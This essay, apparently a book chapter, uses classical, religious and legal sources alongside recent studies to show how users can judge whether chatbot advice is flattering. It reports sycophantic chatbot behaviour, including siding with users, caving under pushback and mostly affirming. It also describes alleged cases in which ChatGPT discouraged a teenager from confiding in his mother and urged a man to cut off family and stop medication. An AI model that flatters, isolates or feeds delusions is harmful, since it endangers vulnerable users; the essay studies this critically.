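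Proverbs 27:6 applies a similar idea to friendship. In the Holy See's *New American Bible* (2002), it begins, "Wounds from a friend may be accepted as well meant". TIPs' *Translation commentary on Proverbs 27:6*, written for Bible translators, explains the wounds as a true friend's criticism. The proverb assumes that the listener already knows who the friend is, and it doesn't imply that anyone who wounds is a friend.

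### False frankness

Flatterers can exploit that gap. Frankness (*parrhesia* in Greek) means telling someone an unwelcome truth for their own good, and Plutarch warns that flatterers fake it. He compares this false frankness to the hollow club of a sham Heracles in a comedy, and to a cushion that seems to support the head but gives way under it.

This flatterer is harsh towards other people, such as his own servants and relatives, because he wants a reputation for hating wrongdoing. He loudly scolds his patron over trifles such as badly placed furniture, a haircut or a neglected dog, but says nothing when the patron neglects his children, insults his wife or squanders his money. If someone shows him a wretched piece of writing, he complains that the paper is rough. King Ptolemy's flatterers would argue with him until midnight over an obscure word, but none of them opposed his cruelty. Plutarch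 compares such a flatterer to a surgeon who uses his lancet to trim the hair and nails of a patient with tumours.

Both habits have counterparts in chatbots. When Anthropic examined sycophantic conversations about relationships, it found that Claude often agreed outright that the other person was in the wrong, although it had heard only the user's account. Such a reply sounds severe, but it criticizes only someone who isn't there. A chatbot that criticizes only trifles would also look frank to anyone counting criticisms. For example, a user might ask for tough feedback on a business plan and get ten corrections to the wording, with no mention that the plan has no customers.

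### The argument and its premises

The reasoning behind the sign has three steps.

1. Good counsel sometimes conflicts with what the listener wants.
2. An adviser who seeks approval avoids such conflicts.
3. A long record without any demand is therefore evidence that the adviser seeks approval.

Good counsel sometimes conflicts with the listener's wishes, but how often depends on the questions. A user who only asks for recipes may never need to hear anything unwelcome. Anthropic gives examples of replies that Claude should avoid, and each leaves out a demand on the user. A chatbot that tells someone their partner is "definitely gaslighting" them should have asked what the partner would say. One that endorses quitting a job tomorrow without a plan should have suggested waiting, and one that calls an expensive purchase "a great investment in yourself" should have suggested that the user could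 go without it.

Experiments provide good evidence that human advisers avoid conflict. In *Do we advise as one likes?* (Luo, Zhang and Pan, 2025), people advised a partner on whether properties were worth more or less than a stated price. The advisers first judged each property alone, then saw the partner's opinion, which the researchers had invented. They tended to switch to the side of a partner who disagreed. They switched more often when the partner was right, but they also switched when the partner was wrong, even when their own pay depended on accuracy. Advisers who were then told that their next round of advice would go to a new partner kept fewer of their switched judgements than those who stayed with the same partner, so part of the switching was social and not a sincere change of mind.

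In two further experiments, partners accepted or rejected each piece of advice, sometimes favoring advice that agreed with them and sometimes advice that didn't. Advisers adapted to whichever kind was being accepted. This qualifies the premise, since an adviser who seeks approval avoids conflict only with listeners who dislike it.

The closest evidence on chatbots is *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (Maier, Wong and colleagues, 2026). Participants decided how to split a possible £97 lottery prize between themselves and a malaria charity, and some first discussed the decision with ChatGPT-5.5 or with another participant. When the researchers put the decision to the model directly, it gave the whole £97 to charity all 20 times. In conversations where it suggested an amount, the average was about £37, almost the same as the human advisers' £36. An automated grader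 found that the model affirmed what the user was doing in 87% of conversations, compared with 47% for the human advisers.

Maier and colleagues say the drop from £97 to £37 happened because the model accommodated the user's perspective. This is plausible, but the drop may not be entirely a fault, because a considerate adviser might hesitate to tell a stranger to give away everything. The advice also had no detectable effect on generosity. Donations averaged £26 after talking to the model, £28 after talking to a person and £30 with no advice, and these differences could be due to chance.

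The step from a missing demand to an approval-seeking adviser is weak for a single conversation. In the same study, open challenges to the user's choice appeared in none of the chatbot's conversations and in only 3% of the human ones. Suppose that a good adviser makes a demand in a share $g$ of relevant conversations and an approval-seeking one in a smaller share $s$. If the conversations are independent, the likelihood ratio after $n$ of them without a demand is

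$$\left(\frac{1-s}{1-g}\right)^{n}$$

If good advisers make demands in 3% of conversations ($g$) and approval-seekers in none ($s$), the ratio is 1.03 after one conversation and only 1.4 after ten. If the rates were instead 20% and 5% (invented figures), the ratio after ten conversations would be 5.6. An absence of demands is therefore useful evidence only over a long record of conversations in which the user's own conduct or plans were in question.

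### What users thought of a chatbot that disagreed

Whether chatbots have a reason to avoid conflict depends partly on how users respond to it. In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, Naveed and Fain (2026) created four personas of GPT-5.4-mini by varying its standing instructions. The objective persona put accuracy ahead of agreement, pushed back on errors, and held its position unless the user gave a real reason to change it. The soft-sycophantic persona led with agreement and raised any concerns gently. The hard-sycophantic persona never told users they were wrong and gave in whenever they objected. The baseline had no added instructions.

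Naveed and Fain first ran the personas through standard tests, including one in which a simulated user kept challenging the model's answers to factual questions. They then recruited two groups of Americans. In the first, 200 people each discussed three policies with a persona: stronger moderation of social media, a four-day working week and a ban on single-use plastics. In the second, 198 people each wrote two emails, one about a wrong delivery and one about noisy neighbours, and revised each after at least two rounds of feedback. Another AI model graded the drafts from 0 to 5 without being told which persona had helped.

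| | Objective | Baseline | Soft-sycophantic | Hard-sycophantic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on neutral questions | 53.0% | 54.3% | 53.6% | 53.6% |
| Accuracy under pressure | 81.9% | 59.6% | 44.7% | 8.7% |
| Cleared both sides of a quarrel | 19% | 25% | 41% | 63% |
| Discussions that changed the user's opinion | 36% | 38% | 36% | 39% |
| Discussions that lowered the user's confidence | 14% | 4% | 7% | 10% |
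| Average gain in email score | 0.34 | 0.29 | 0.32 | 0.24 |

The personas were about equally accurate on neutral questions, so the instructions hadn't changed how much the model knew. The personas differed in whether the model stuck to a correct answer.

In this study, disagreement lowered users' approval, and they liked the objective persona least even though it was the most reliable. On five-point scales, after adjustment for topic and starting opinions, they rated it 0.7 to 0.8 points lower for respect than each of the others, and 0.5 to 0.6 points lower for satisfaction. They also trusted it about half a point less than the baseline. But neither sycophantic persona scored significantly higher than the baseline, which already agreed with users a great deal.

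It is less clear whether the disagreement helped users. Naveed and Fain found no significant difference in how often opinions changed, and on contested policy questions a change of opinion isn't necessarily an improvement. Users lost confidence more often with the objective persona than with the baseline, though the evidence for an overall difference between personas weakened after correction for the number of outcomes tested. In the email study, people who worked with the objective persona added 15 words on average, compared with 7 to 9 for the others, although only the gap with the soft-sycophantic persona was statistically clear. Final quality didn't differ detectably, and the margins of error allow for an advantage over the baseline of at most about 0.2 points out of 5. So the objective persona may have led people to do slightly more work without detectably improving the result, at least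 on an easy task that most of them could already do well.

The study doesn't show why users rated the objective persona lower. The persona was also instructed to skip unnecessary praise and be brief, so users may have disliked its manner more than its disagreement. Users also weren't choosing between true and false answers, because Naveed and Fain measured accuracy in separate tests.

### Grief, abusive groups and world-saving missions

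This test most clearly raises false alarms when the listener is bereaved. Cacciatore, Thieleman and colleagues (2021) surveyed 372 grieving adults for *What is good grief support?*, three quarters of whom had lost a child. Most wanted people to listen and be present, and they generally didn't want advice, except from others who had been through a similar loss. Of those with pets or other animals in their lives, 89% were satisfied with the animals' support, compared with 52% for friends and 40% for family. The sample was 91% female and came largely through bereavement organisations and social media, so the exact figures may not generalise. But in *Support needs, support use and perceived helpfulness of support*, people bereaved during the COVID-19 pandemic similarly complained that family and friends offered platitudes and unsolicited advice instead of just listening.

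A chatbot that comforts a grieving user without suggesting anything is often doing the right thing. The user hasn't asked what to do, so the reply is comfort and not counsel, and the sign doesn't apply. Plutarch makes a similar exception for misfortune. When children fall, he writes, their nurses pick them up, wash them and straighten their clothes before scolding them.

Even so, some grieving people want to be told what to do. In *Support Needs and Experiences of People Bereaved by Suicide*, a 24-year-old woman who had lost her brother said she would have benefited from "direct instructions" for finding support, because she was too exhausted to look for it herself. Such instructions would have asked something of her, but they would also have spared her the search.

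Listeners can also make the opposite error and trust an adviser merely for being demanding. They would then trust abusive groups, which may ask for a member's savings, evenings and old friends. Such groups' demands mostly benefit the leader or the group. Some are also humiliating, such as regular public confession, so it isn't enough to ask whether a demand hurts the listener's pride. Hardship proves little even when a person chooses it. In an early Christian story, the desert monk Heron fasted more strictly than his brothers but still obeyed a false angel and died as a result.

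The hardest case is a chatbot that exaggerates a user's importance by telling them they have made a discovery that could save the world. The user may then have to work through the night, spend money and write to governments. These demands are heavy and appear to serve other people, but they all rest on a flattering belief about the user, and accepting them makes the user feel more important. A good adviser would demand something less pleasant, such as asking a specialist to look for the mistake.

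### Which demands count

A demand is evidence that an adviser isn't seeking approval if it serves the listener or the people the listener affects and also lowers the listener's self-regard somewhat. Both conditions are necessary. When a group leader humiliates a member, the member loses self-regard, but the humiliation doesn't serve the member or the people the member affects. Giving a user a mission to save the world may seem to serve others, but it doesn't lower the user's self-regard at all.

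| Demand | Whom it serves | Effect on self-regard | Counts? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apologise to your sister for that remark | Listener and sister | Lowers it | Yes |
| Wait a month, because your plan to resign looks rash | Listener | Lowers it slightly | Yes |
| Change the font in your business plan | Listener, barely | Hardly any | No |
| Confess your failings to the leader every week | Leader | Lowers it | No |
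| Tell the world about your discovery | Nobody, if the discovery is false | Raises it | No |

Plenty of good advice fails the self-regard condition. "Finish the course of antibiotics" asks for effort and serves the listener, but few people would resent hearing it. An approval-seeking adviser can say it without risking disapproval, so it is weak evidence of whether the adviser is trustworthy. The condition about whom the demand serves matters most for people who have been mistreated. Advice to apologise to a violent partner would lower the listener's self-regard and harm them.

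A user can apply this test by rereading conversations in which their own behaviour was in question and checking whether the chatbot ever made a demand that counts. If the chatbot has just made one, Plutarch's cushion suggests a quicker check, which is to object without giving a new reason and see whether the chatbot gives way. In Naveed and Fain's pressure test, the hard-sycophantic persona had changed its answer on 86% of the questions by the end of the first two turns, and the objective persona on 29%. That gives a likelihood ratio of about 3, but the personas were two extremes and the questions were factual. Anthropic describes a more typical case, in which a user asked whether their texts were anxious and clingy. One Claude model reversed itself when the user pushed back. A later model replied that the texts weren't clingy, but that the user had been describing anxious thoughts throughout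 the conversation.

An adviser who still thinks the user owes an apology hasn't given way by accepting that the user won't make one. Giving way would mean withdrawing the judgement, and the adviser can keep it without pressing the point with the vehemence that Hobbes distrusted.

Demands that the user requests are weaker evidence. Someone who tells a chatbot to be hard on them has made hardness the pleasing answer.

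## Isolation and secrecy

Flattery works best on a listener who consults nobody else, because a friend or relative might point out what the flatterer has left out. Spiritual directors and judges have therefore distrusted advisers who keep other people away. But listeners often have their own reasons for keeping a problem private, so secrecy alone doesn't show that the adviser is at fault.

### The seducer's secret

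In *Spiritual Exercises*, Ignatius of Loyola gives fourteen rules for people in the first "week" of his month-long programme of prayer. In the thirteenth, he compares the devil to a man trying to seduce the daughter of a good father or the wife of a good husband. The seducer wants her to keep his words secret, because he knows his plan will fail if she tells her father or husband. Ignatius thinks the devil also wants the people he tempts to keep his temptations secret, so he advises them to tell a good confessor, or another spiritual person who knows the devil's deceits.

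The rule doesn't condemn all secrecy. The father and husband in the comparison are good, and Ignatius doesn't say what a daughter should do if her father is the danger. The remedy is also fairly private, since the listener tells one experienced person, and a confessor has to keep what he hears to himself.

The rule is based on motive. An adviser whose plan would fail if others heard of it has a reason to ask for secrecy, while an honest adviser usually has none. The sign can matter even if a chatbot has no plan. Some users like to hear that nobody else understands them, and training on user approval could encourage such remarks for that reason alone.

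### Heron, Serapion and the bad elder

John Cassian, a monk who wrote down the teaching of the Egyptian desert in the early fifth century, gives a case where isolation came before the deception. In his *Conference 2*, an abbot named Moses explains how a monk named Heron came to obey a false angel. Heron had lived in the desert for fifty years and fasted more strictly than his brothers. He kept to his cell so closely that he wouldn't join them even for the Easter meal, in case a few beans relaxed his discipline. The angel assured him that his merits put him beyond all danger, and one night he threw himself down a deep well to prove it. The brothers got him out almost dead, and he died on the third day, still believing in the vision.

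The angel never asked Heron to keep a secret. Heron had already stopped listening to anyone, and Moses blames Heron's death on his preferring his own judgement to his brethren's advice. Even the fall hadn't changed his mind by the time they reached him.

Moses's remedy is to tell the elders everything, including one's thoughts. He supports it with Abbot Serapion's story about his own boyhood. Every day after supper, Serapion stole a biscuit and ate it in secret. The theft tormented him, but he couldn't stop. One evening his teacher, Theonas, spoke to some visitors about gluttony and the power of hidden thoughts. Serapion burst into tears, pulled the biscuit from his clothes and confessed. Theonas told him that the confession alone had freed him, and Serapion reported that he never felt the urge again. Moses concludes that a bad thought weakens as soon as someone reveals it, even before the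 elder has judged it.

This is one man's testimony about a habit he already knew was wrong. Heron was proud of what he was doing and would have seen nothing to confess. Disclosure alone probably helps less with a false belief than with a guilty habit, because a person with a false belief also needs the listener to disagree.

The listener may also respond badly. Cassian's friend Germanus objects that monks hide their thoughts because they have heard of an elder who scolded a brother for confessing. Moses agrees and adds that most old men owe their authority to age, not character. He describes a young monk who confessed to an elder that he felt sexual temptation. The elder called him a disgrace, unworthy of the name of monk, and the young man despaired and set off for a village to find a wife. Another elder, Apollos, met him on the way, noticed his gloom and coaxed the story out of him. Apollos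 said that he felt the same temptations every day, and asked him to wait one day before leaving.

Moses still wants young monks to disclose everything, but only to elders who have lived well since their youth, which is a kind of track record. He also wants the monks never to trust their own judgement, which turns counsel into obedience. An elder who hears every thought and has the final say has the same power as the leader of an abusive group. The story supports a more modest rule, that people should tell someone and, if that goes badly, tell someone else.

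### Undue influence in contract law

Courts have had to decide when an adviser's pressure is strong enough to undo an agreement. The California case *Odorizzi v. Bloomfield School District* (1966) concerned Donald Odorizzi, a schoolteacher whom police arrested in June 1964 on charges of homosexual activity. By his account, he had gone 40 hours without sleep when the district superintendent and his school's principal came to his apartment. He alleged that they said they had his best interests at heart, there was no time to consult a lawyer, and the district would dismiss him and publicise the arrest if he didn't resign immediately. He signed a resignation. The criminal case failed the following month, but the district wouldn't take him back, so he sued.

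The appeal court found no duress or fraud in his complaint, but it did find grounds for undue influence, meaning persuasion "which overcomes the will without convincing the judgment". The court was deciding only whether his case could go ahead, so it took his account as true. It listed seven features that tend to accompany such persuasion:

- discussion at an unusual or inappropriate time
- completion of the deal in an unusual place
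- an insistent demand to finish at once
- extreme emphasis on the consequences of delay
- several persuaders against one person
- no third-party advisers on that person's side
- statements that there is no time to consult financial advisers or lawyers

No single feature is decisive, but a court may call the persuasion excessive when several occur together, even if the persuaders said nothing false. Page's *The Law Of Contracts* describes a related pattern in cases where the weaker party is in the stronger party's custody. Courts in those cases have held it against the stronger party when he kept independent advisers away, and also when the weaker party received no independent advice, even if nobody had shut advisers out.

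Consulting a chatbot alone is weak evidence of bad advice, because people ordinarily use chatbots that way. A more informative sign is the chatbot discouraging the user from seeking other advice. Suppose, with invented figures, that 1 piece of counsel in 100 is bad, and that the user has no other adviser in 95% of bad cases and 90% of good ones. Having no other adviser is then only about 1.06 times as likely when the counsel is bad. Suppose also that the chatbot discourages the user from asking someone else in 10% of bad cases and 0.2% of good ones. Discouragement is then 50 times as likely when the counsel is bad, and seeing it raises the chance of bad counsel from 1% to about 34%. A user should therefore take it seriously, but its absence lowers the chance only to 0.9%, because most bad counsel doesn't include it.

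### Four kinds of separation

A listener can end up alone with an adviser in four ways, and they differ a great deal as evidence.

| | Example | As evidence of bad counsel |
|---|---|---|
| Privacy the listener chooses | Asking a chatbot about an embarrassing rash | Almost none |
| Secrecy the adviser asks for | "Don't mention this to your sister yet" | Strong, unless the person kept out is a danger |
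| Disparagement of other people | "Your friends have never really understood you" | Depends on the grounds for it |
| Displacement | Ringing a friend less because the chatbot has already helped | Weak, though it is a cost in itself |

People often choose to seek advice in private. *Global study finds a third of young people have an AI companion* (Crossmap News, 2026) describes a survey by Young Life, a Christian youth organisation, of adolescents and young adults in 11 countries. More than a third had an AI companion, and most of those found it easier to confide in than some of their friends or relatives. Germanus would have understood this preference, since a chatbot is unlikely to call anyone a disgrace. The preference shows that people fear being judged, but it isn't evidence of how good the advice is.

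### Secrecy and the Raine case

The best-known allegation that a chatbot asked for secrecy comes from *Raine v. OpenAI*, filed in August 2025 by the parents of Adam Raine, a Californian teenager who had died by suicide that April. They allege that ChatGPT told him it was wise not to open up to his mother about his pain. They also allege that when he considered leaving a sign for his family to find, so that someone would stop him, the chatbot urged him not to. OpenAI denies that ChatGPT caused his death, and said in its court filing that the chatbot had directed him to seek help more than 100 times.

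Both accounts could be accurate. A chatbot can recommend a helpline many times and still discourage a particular conversation with a parent. If it did, the discouragement is better evidence of the quality of its counsel, because standard referrals to professionals accompany both good and bad counsel.

According to *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026), the parents argue that ChatGPT was a defective product that was less safe than an ordinary customer would expect. Their case doesn't rest on undue influence. In January 2026 a San Francisco judge ordered that their suit be coordinated with others against OpenAI. Daily Journal's *OpenAI faces coordinated state cases claiming ChatGPT caused suicides* (2026) puts the total at 13. On 1 December 2026, KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight* reported that the families were still finding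 out whether the law can hold OpenAI responsible, so the claims about what ChatGPT did to Adam Raine remain allegations.

### Disparagement and the Torres case

Eugene Torres, a 42-year-old accountant, told the New York Times reporter Kashmir Hill about a chatbot that went further than asking for secrecy. He had used ChatGPT for routine office tasks before he asked it about the idea that reality is a simulation, according to eWeek's *Inside the AI Conversations Pushing People to the Brink* (2025). The chatbot seemed to confirm the theory and told Torres that he was one of the "Breakers", souls placed in false systems to wake them from within (Ha, 2025, *Spiraling with ChatGPT*). Torres cut off his family and friends after it reportedly encouraged him to do so. It also reportedly encouraged him to give up his sleeping pills and anti-anxiety medication and take more ketamine.

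ChatGPT told Torres that he was one of the few people waking up. It didn't mention his friends and family, but the story implied that anyone who doubted it was still asleep and that their doubts were no reason to reconsider. A belief like this gives a person grounds to dismiss criticism even if the adviser never disparages anyone directly.

Gruber (2025) objects that Hill's report contains plenty of evidence that ChatGPT fed Torres's delusions but none that it caused them. This is a fair criticism of the report's opening line, and one man's history can't settle the question of cause. But advice to cut off other people is a warning sign whether or not ChatGPT started the delusions. Someone who is changing his medication needs people around him who might notice that he is getting worse, so telling him to drop all of them is dangerous.

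Milder disparagement, such as Claude's one-sided verdicts on relationship quarrels, is probably much more common, but its effect on users is less clear. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) tested whether discussing a conflict with a sycophantic chatbot makes people think worse of the other person. Among 1,099 participants, a single conversation with the sycophantic chatbot led to no more blame of the other person than one with a neutral chatbot, and no less consideration of their perspective. Cheng and colleagues' participants were less willing to repair a quarrel after approval than after criticism, so agreement may harm a relationship mainly by leaving out criticism the user needed, rather than by making the user more hostile.

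### How a chatbot takes the place of company

An adviser can displace the other people in someone's life without disparaging them. Ibrahim and colleagues examined this displacement in five preregistered studies with 3,075 participants, mostly using two versions of the same GPT-4o model. They instructed the sycophantic version to agree with users and support their views. For the neutral version, they ran each reply through the model a second time to remove any validating language. This gave them the neutral comparison that Cheng and colleagues lacked, although a chatbot with all validation removed is probably less warm than the ones people normally use.

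In the first study, 228 people valued understanding, care and recognition of their strengths much more from people close to them than from an AI, but valued practical information about equally from both. In the second, 391 people discussed a personal problem with one of the chatbots. They rated the sycophantic version higher for understanding, care and recognition of their strengths, the kinds of support that the first group had valued more from people close to them, but no higher for information.

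In the third study, each of 592 participants named a friend, partner or relative they would normally consult about a problem, then discussed the problem with one of the chatbots. Those who used the sycophantic version expected to need more effort to make their confidant understand them, by 0.18 standard deviations. This means that a randomly chosen person from the sycophantic group would expect more effort than a randomly chosen person from the other group about 55% of the time, compared with 50% if the chatbots had the same effect. People in the sycophantic group were also more likely to feel that they had already talked the problem through enough, by 0.26 standard deviations. Ibrahim and colleagues measured only expectations, and the participants didn't go on to talk to their confidants.

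In the fourth study, 1,364 Americans either had 12 conversations over three weeks with a sycophantic, neutral or challenging chatbot, or had no AI conversations. The conversations were about questionable actions, such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep, where uncritical support could do harm. By the end, people with the sycophantic chatbot were nearly as inclined to take personal problems to it as to close friends and family. They rated their satisfaction with real-world social interactions 5.51 out of 7, compared with 5.70 in the neutral group. Time spent with other people didn't differ detectably.

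Ibrahim and colleagues think that effortless understanding from a chatbot raises the standard by which people judge their friends. In the neutral group, participants felt better understood by people than by the chatbot, by 0.56 points. In the sycophantic group the gap was only 0.13 points, and this narrowing statistically accounted for 41% of the difference in social satisfaction. The 41% estimate is weaker evidence than the randomised comparison, because the researchers couldn't randomly assign how understood people felt. The effects were no larger among people with weaker social networks, so the danger isn't limited to isolated people.

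These differences are too small for a user to notice. Someone who finds a friend slightly more tiresome this month can't tell whether the chatbot, the friend or something else is responsible. But the differences could still matter across hundreds of millions of users.

AI can also displace human contact without flattering its users. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, paid 625 active ChatGPT users in the United States to give up AI assistants for two weeks or one day, and used software to block more than thirty assistants. About 84% of participants used ChatGPT mostly for productivity, and only 3.2% of the conversations collected concerned relationships or personal reflection. The two-week group became less lonely than the one-day group, by 0.10 standard deviations. They also saw more people in person, while their working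 hours didn't change detectably. In written answers, 42% reported little or no change in their social lives, but 8% described asking friends, relatives or colleagues for help that they would otherwise have sought from AI.

Participants knew which group they were in and reported their own loneliness, so some may have reported the improvement they expected. The one-day break for the control group was meant to limit this. The difference in loneliness was still there two weeks after the experiment (0.16 standard deviations), but only 66% of the control group answered that survey, compared with 76% of the two-week group. Abstaining had no clear effect on mood or general well-being.

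If the result holds, even a chatbot that gives excellent advice about spreadsheets can leave its user with fewer reasons to talk to colleagues. This displacement is therefore poor evidence that any particular piece of advice is bad, but it matters because the user gradually loses contact with people who could check the advice.

*Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions* (Gault, 2026) reports on a Gallup study of about 16,000 people aged 15 to 22 in 16 countries, which found that 33% had used AI as a companion and 68% had asked it for advice. Those who used AI as a friend reported more loneliness, but surveys can't establish the cause. The researchers warned that loneliness may lead people to AI, that AI may affect their social lives, or that something else may explain both. About 93% of the young people had at least one strong in-person friendship, so most of those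 who used AI as a companion also had friends.

### When secrecy is good advice

Suppose a woman asks a chatbot how to leave a violent partner who reads her phone. Good advice might be to tell him nothing until she is safe, delete the conversation and keep her documents at a friend's house. This advice asks for secrecy, describes her partner as dangerous and ends in separation. If she treated secrecy as proof of bad counsel, she would reject advice that could save her life. A gay teenager whose parents would throw him out may also need to hide a conversation from them. Cassian gives an ancient example of justified distance, in which a monk sets out to obey a false angel who tells him to sacrifice his son, but the boy sees his father sharpening a knife and runs away.

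Good advice in these cases still leaves room for talking to other people. The woman could talk to a domestic violence adviser, a doctor or a friend who has no contact with her partner. The teenager could talk to a teacher, an aunt or a helpline. Odorizzi's case shows that the need for secrecy is compatible with the need for outside advice. In 1964 he had good reason to hide his arrest from the public, and the threat to publicise it helped to make him sign. He also needed a lawyer, who could have advised him in confidence.

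A useful question is therefore whom the advice excludes and why. The woman's secrecy covers one man, because of something he has done to her, whereas Torres's separation covered his family and friends generally, because of a theory the chatbot had encouraged. But a frightened person can be mistaken about what others have done, and may believe, for example, that her whole family is spying on her. The breadth of the secrecy is then a better guide than the reason for it, because an honest adviser who believed her completely would still want someone outside the family to hear her story.

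Advice to keep away from people can also be sound for less dramatic reasons. A doctor may tell a recovering alcoholic to avoid drinking companions, and a lawyer may tell a client not to discuss a case. Neither would object if the patient or client sought a second opinion.

### Showing the conversation to someone

The user test that still works in these cases is whether the user could show the advice to someone they trust, and what happens when they do. Dana could apply it to her brother's loan in four steps.

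1. She picks someone who has nothing to gain from the loan and has disagreed with her before, and who poses no danger to her.
2. She tells the chatbot, "I'm going to show this conversation to my friend Ruth before I decide," and notes the reply.
3. She shows Ruth the conversation itself, including her own messages, and doesn't say which answer she is hoping for.
4. If Ruth objects to the advice, Dana takes the objection back to the chatbot.

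At the second step, a good adviser might suggest what to ask Ruth. If the adviser replies that Ruth wouldn't understand, or that the matter would be better kept between adviser and user, that is a serious warning. An encouraging reply is only mildly reassuring, because a developer can easily train a chatbot to approve of plans to consult someone else.

Ruth needs the full conversation because a summary would leave out whatever Dana doesn't think important. Ruth may notice that Dana never mentioned an earlier loan that her brother failed to repay. The advice would then be unreliable, though the fault would lie in Dana's account rather than the chatbot. At the fourth step, a good adviser answers the objection or changes the advice. An adviser that instead calls Ruth jealous or narrow-minded is disparaging someone it knows almost nothing about.

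Dana may not want to show the conversation to anyone. If she is embarrassed about her savings, that is ordinary privacy, and she could cover up the figures or choose someone else. If she is reluctant because she expects Ruth to call the plan foolish, she has already thought of an objection and should find out whether the chatbot can answer it.

The test can miss bad counsel when the confidant shares the user's belief, as members of an online group devoted to it would. A friend may also go along with the user to avoid a quarrel, as the human advisers in Luo and colleagues' experiments tended to do. Looking only for requests for secrecy would also be a mistake, because a chatbot may instead tell a user to announce a world-changing discovery. The problem then appears only when someone who knows the subject reads the conversation. The choice of confidant therefore matters, as Ignatius recognised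 when he asked for a person who knew the enemy's deceits. Ruth can often notice pressure or a missing fact without special knowledge, but checking for honest error in a technical matter takes a second opinion from someone who knows the subject.

People may also skip the test when they most need it. In Ibrahim and colleagues' third study, the sycophantic chatbot left people feeling they had already talked enough, which is a reason not to ring a friend. Others have nobody suitable to ring. In the Gallup study, young people with none of the kinds of friendship it examined were especially likely to lack a trusted adult outside the family. For them, a doctor, a school counsellor or a helpline may be the nearest equivalent of Ignatius's confessor, since each can hear the whole story and will normally keep it private.

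## Interest and goodwill: who gains from the advice

Dana chose Ruth to read her conversation partly because Ruth had nothing to gain from the loan. Hobbes set the same condition for counsellors, and much older texts explain how to check for a conflict of interest.

### Ben Sira's counsellors and the Didache's guests

The Jewish teacher Ben Sira, writing in the early second century BC, tells readers to find out what a counsellor wants before taking his advice, since "he also may be thinking of himself" (*Sirach* 37, USCCB). He then lists people not to consult on particular subjects, including a merchant about business, a buyer about value, a coward about war and a miser about generosity.

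Only some of the people Ben Sira warns about stand to gain from their advice. The buyer profits if the seller thinks the goods are worth little. The coward gains nothing by advising against a war, but fear distorts his judgement, and he may believe what he says. Ben Sira also ties each warning to a subject, so a buyer who can't be trusted on the price of a field may still give good advice about a war. A listener therefore has to ask whether the adviser has an interest in the specific question.

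Ben Sira recommends consulting someone who keeps the commandments, is like-minded and "will grieve for you if you fall". Such a person also has a stake in the outcome, but wants the same result as the listener. Like-mindedness is a riskier criterion, because the flatterer Plutarch describes imitates it.

The *Didache* (trans. Kirsopp Lake, 1912), an early Christian church manual, guards against idle men who posed as prophets because congregations fed and housed travelling preachers. Under its rules, an apostle who stays three days is a false prophet, and so is one who asks for money when he leaves. A prophet who orders a meal while speaking "in a spirit" may not eat it. If he demands money in that state, nobody should listen unless the money is for people in need. An ordinary traveller who wants to settle must work for his bread, and one who refuses is "making traffic of Christ".

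Hosts could apply these rules without judging the prophecy, and the manual forbade them to test a prophet while he spoke in the spirit. The rules also left little profit for a fraud, who could pass by leaving after two days but would gain only two days' food. The exception for the needy was easier to abuse, since a fraud could collect for the poor and keep the money. The three-day limit would also condemn an honest apostle who fell ill on the road.

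Payment alone doesn't disqualify an adviser, because a true prophet who settles in the community "is worthy of his food". This matters for chatbots, since nearly every useful adviser needs some source of money.

### What disclosure does to advice

Medicine has relied heavily on telling patients about conflicts of interest. Cain and Banker (2020), in *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?*, write that physicians increasingly have to limit their conflicts and disclose any that remain, such as consulting work for a company whose drug they might prescribe. They argue that most of the resulting bias is unintentional. When the best treatment is uncertain, doctors can come to believe that the option that pays them is also right for the patient. During the opioid crisis, for example, many doctors with ties to the manufacturers could plausibly believe that the drugs were right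 for their patients' pain.

Disclosure leaves the listener to correct for this bias. *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, 2005) tested whether listeners can. In the experiment, which Cain's dissertation of the same title describes in full, 147 students acted as advisers or estimators over six rounds. In each round, an estimator saw a jar of coins from about three feet away for ten seconds, then guessed its value and earned more for a closer guess. An adviser, who had examined the jar closely and knew it held between $10 and $30, sent the estimator a suggested value.

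Some advisers earned more when the estimator guessed accurately, and others when the estimator guessed too high. Half of the estimators advised by the second group read a note in large bold type disclosing how their adviser was paid. The jars were worth $18.16 on average.

| Average per round | Aligned pay | Hidden conflict | Disclosed conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adviser's suggestion | $16.48 | $20.16 | $24.16 |
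| Suggestion minus adviser's private estimate | $0.82 | $3.32 | $7.10 |
| Estimator's guess | $14.21 | $16.81 | $18.14 |
| Distance between guess and suggestion | $3.61 | $5.17 | $7.64 |
| Estimator's error | $5.25 | $5.14 | $6.69 |
| Estimator's earnings | $1.64 | $1.59 | $1.25 |

With disclosure, advisers exaggerated more than twice as much. Their suggestions rose by $4.00, but estimators discounted them by only about $2.50 more, an increase that could be due to chance. Estimators made larger errors and seem to have earned less, although the drop in earnings fell just short of statistical significance.

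Cain and colleagues suggest two reasons for the exaggeration. One, which they call moral licensing, is that advisers may feel less guilty about misleading someone who has been warned. The other is that advisers may inflate their advice because they expect the listener to discount it.

The coin jars were a flawed test because people tended to underestimate their value, so a hidden push upwards sometimes moved guesses closer to the truth. This helps explain why a hidden conflict did no measurable harm to accuracy. A follow-up in Cain, Loewenstein and Moore's *When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect* (2011) used the sale prices of four houses in Pittsburgh, which participants could judge better. The houses sold for between $175,000 and about $200,000. Advisers with aligned pay suggested about $204,500 on average, those with a hidden conflict $236,137, and those who had to write out their conflict by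 hand $255,394. Listeners discounted the disclosed advice significantly this time, but still earned less than those who knew nothing of the conflict.

Disclosure can also make bad advice harder to refuse. *The Limits of Transparency* (Loewenstein, Cain and Sah, 2011) describes an experiment in which people chose between two dice rolls for prizes, one worth more than twice as much as the other on average. Some advisers gained only if the chooser took the worse roll. When these advisers recommended the worse roll, 52% of choosers took it if the conflict of interest was hidden, and 81% did if the adviser disclosed the conflict. Choosers who knew about the conflict trusted the advice less but felt more uncomfortable turning it down, partly because refusing would imply that the adviser was corrupt. They complied less often if they could choose in private or had time to think.

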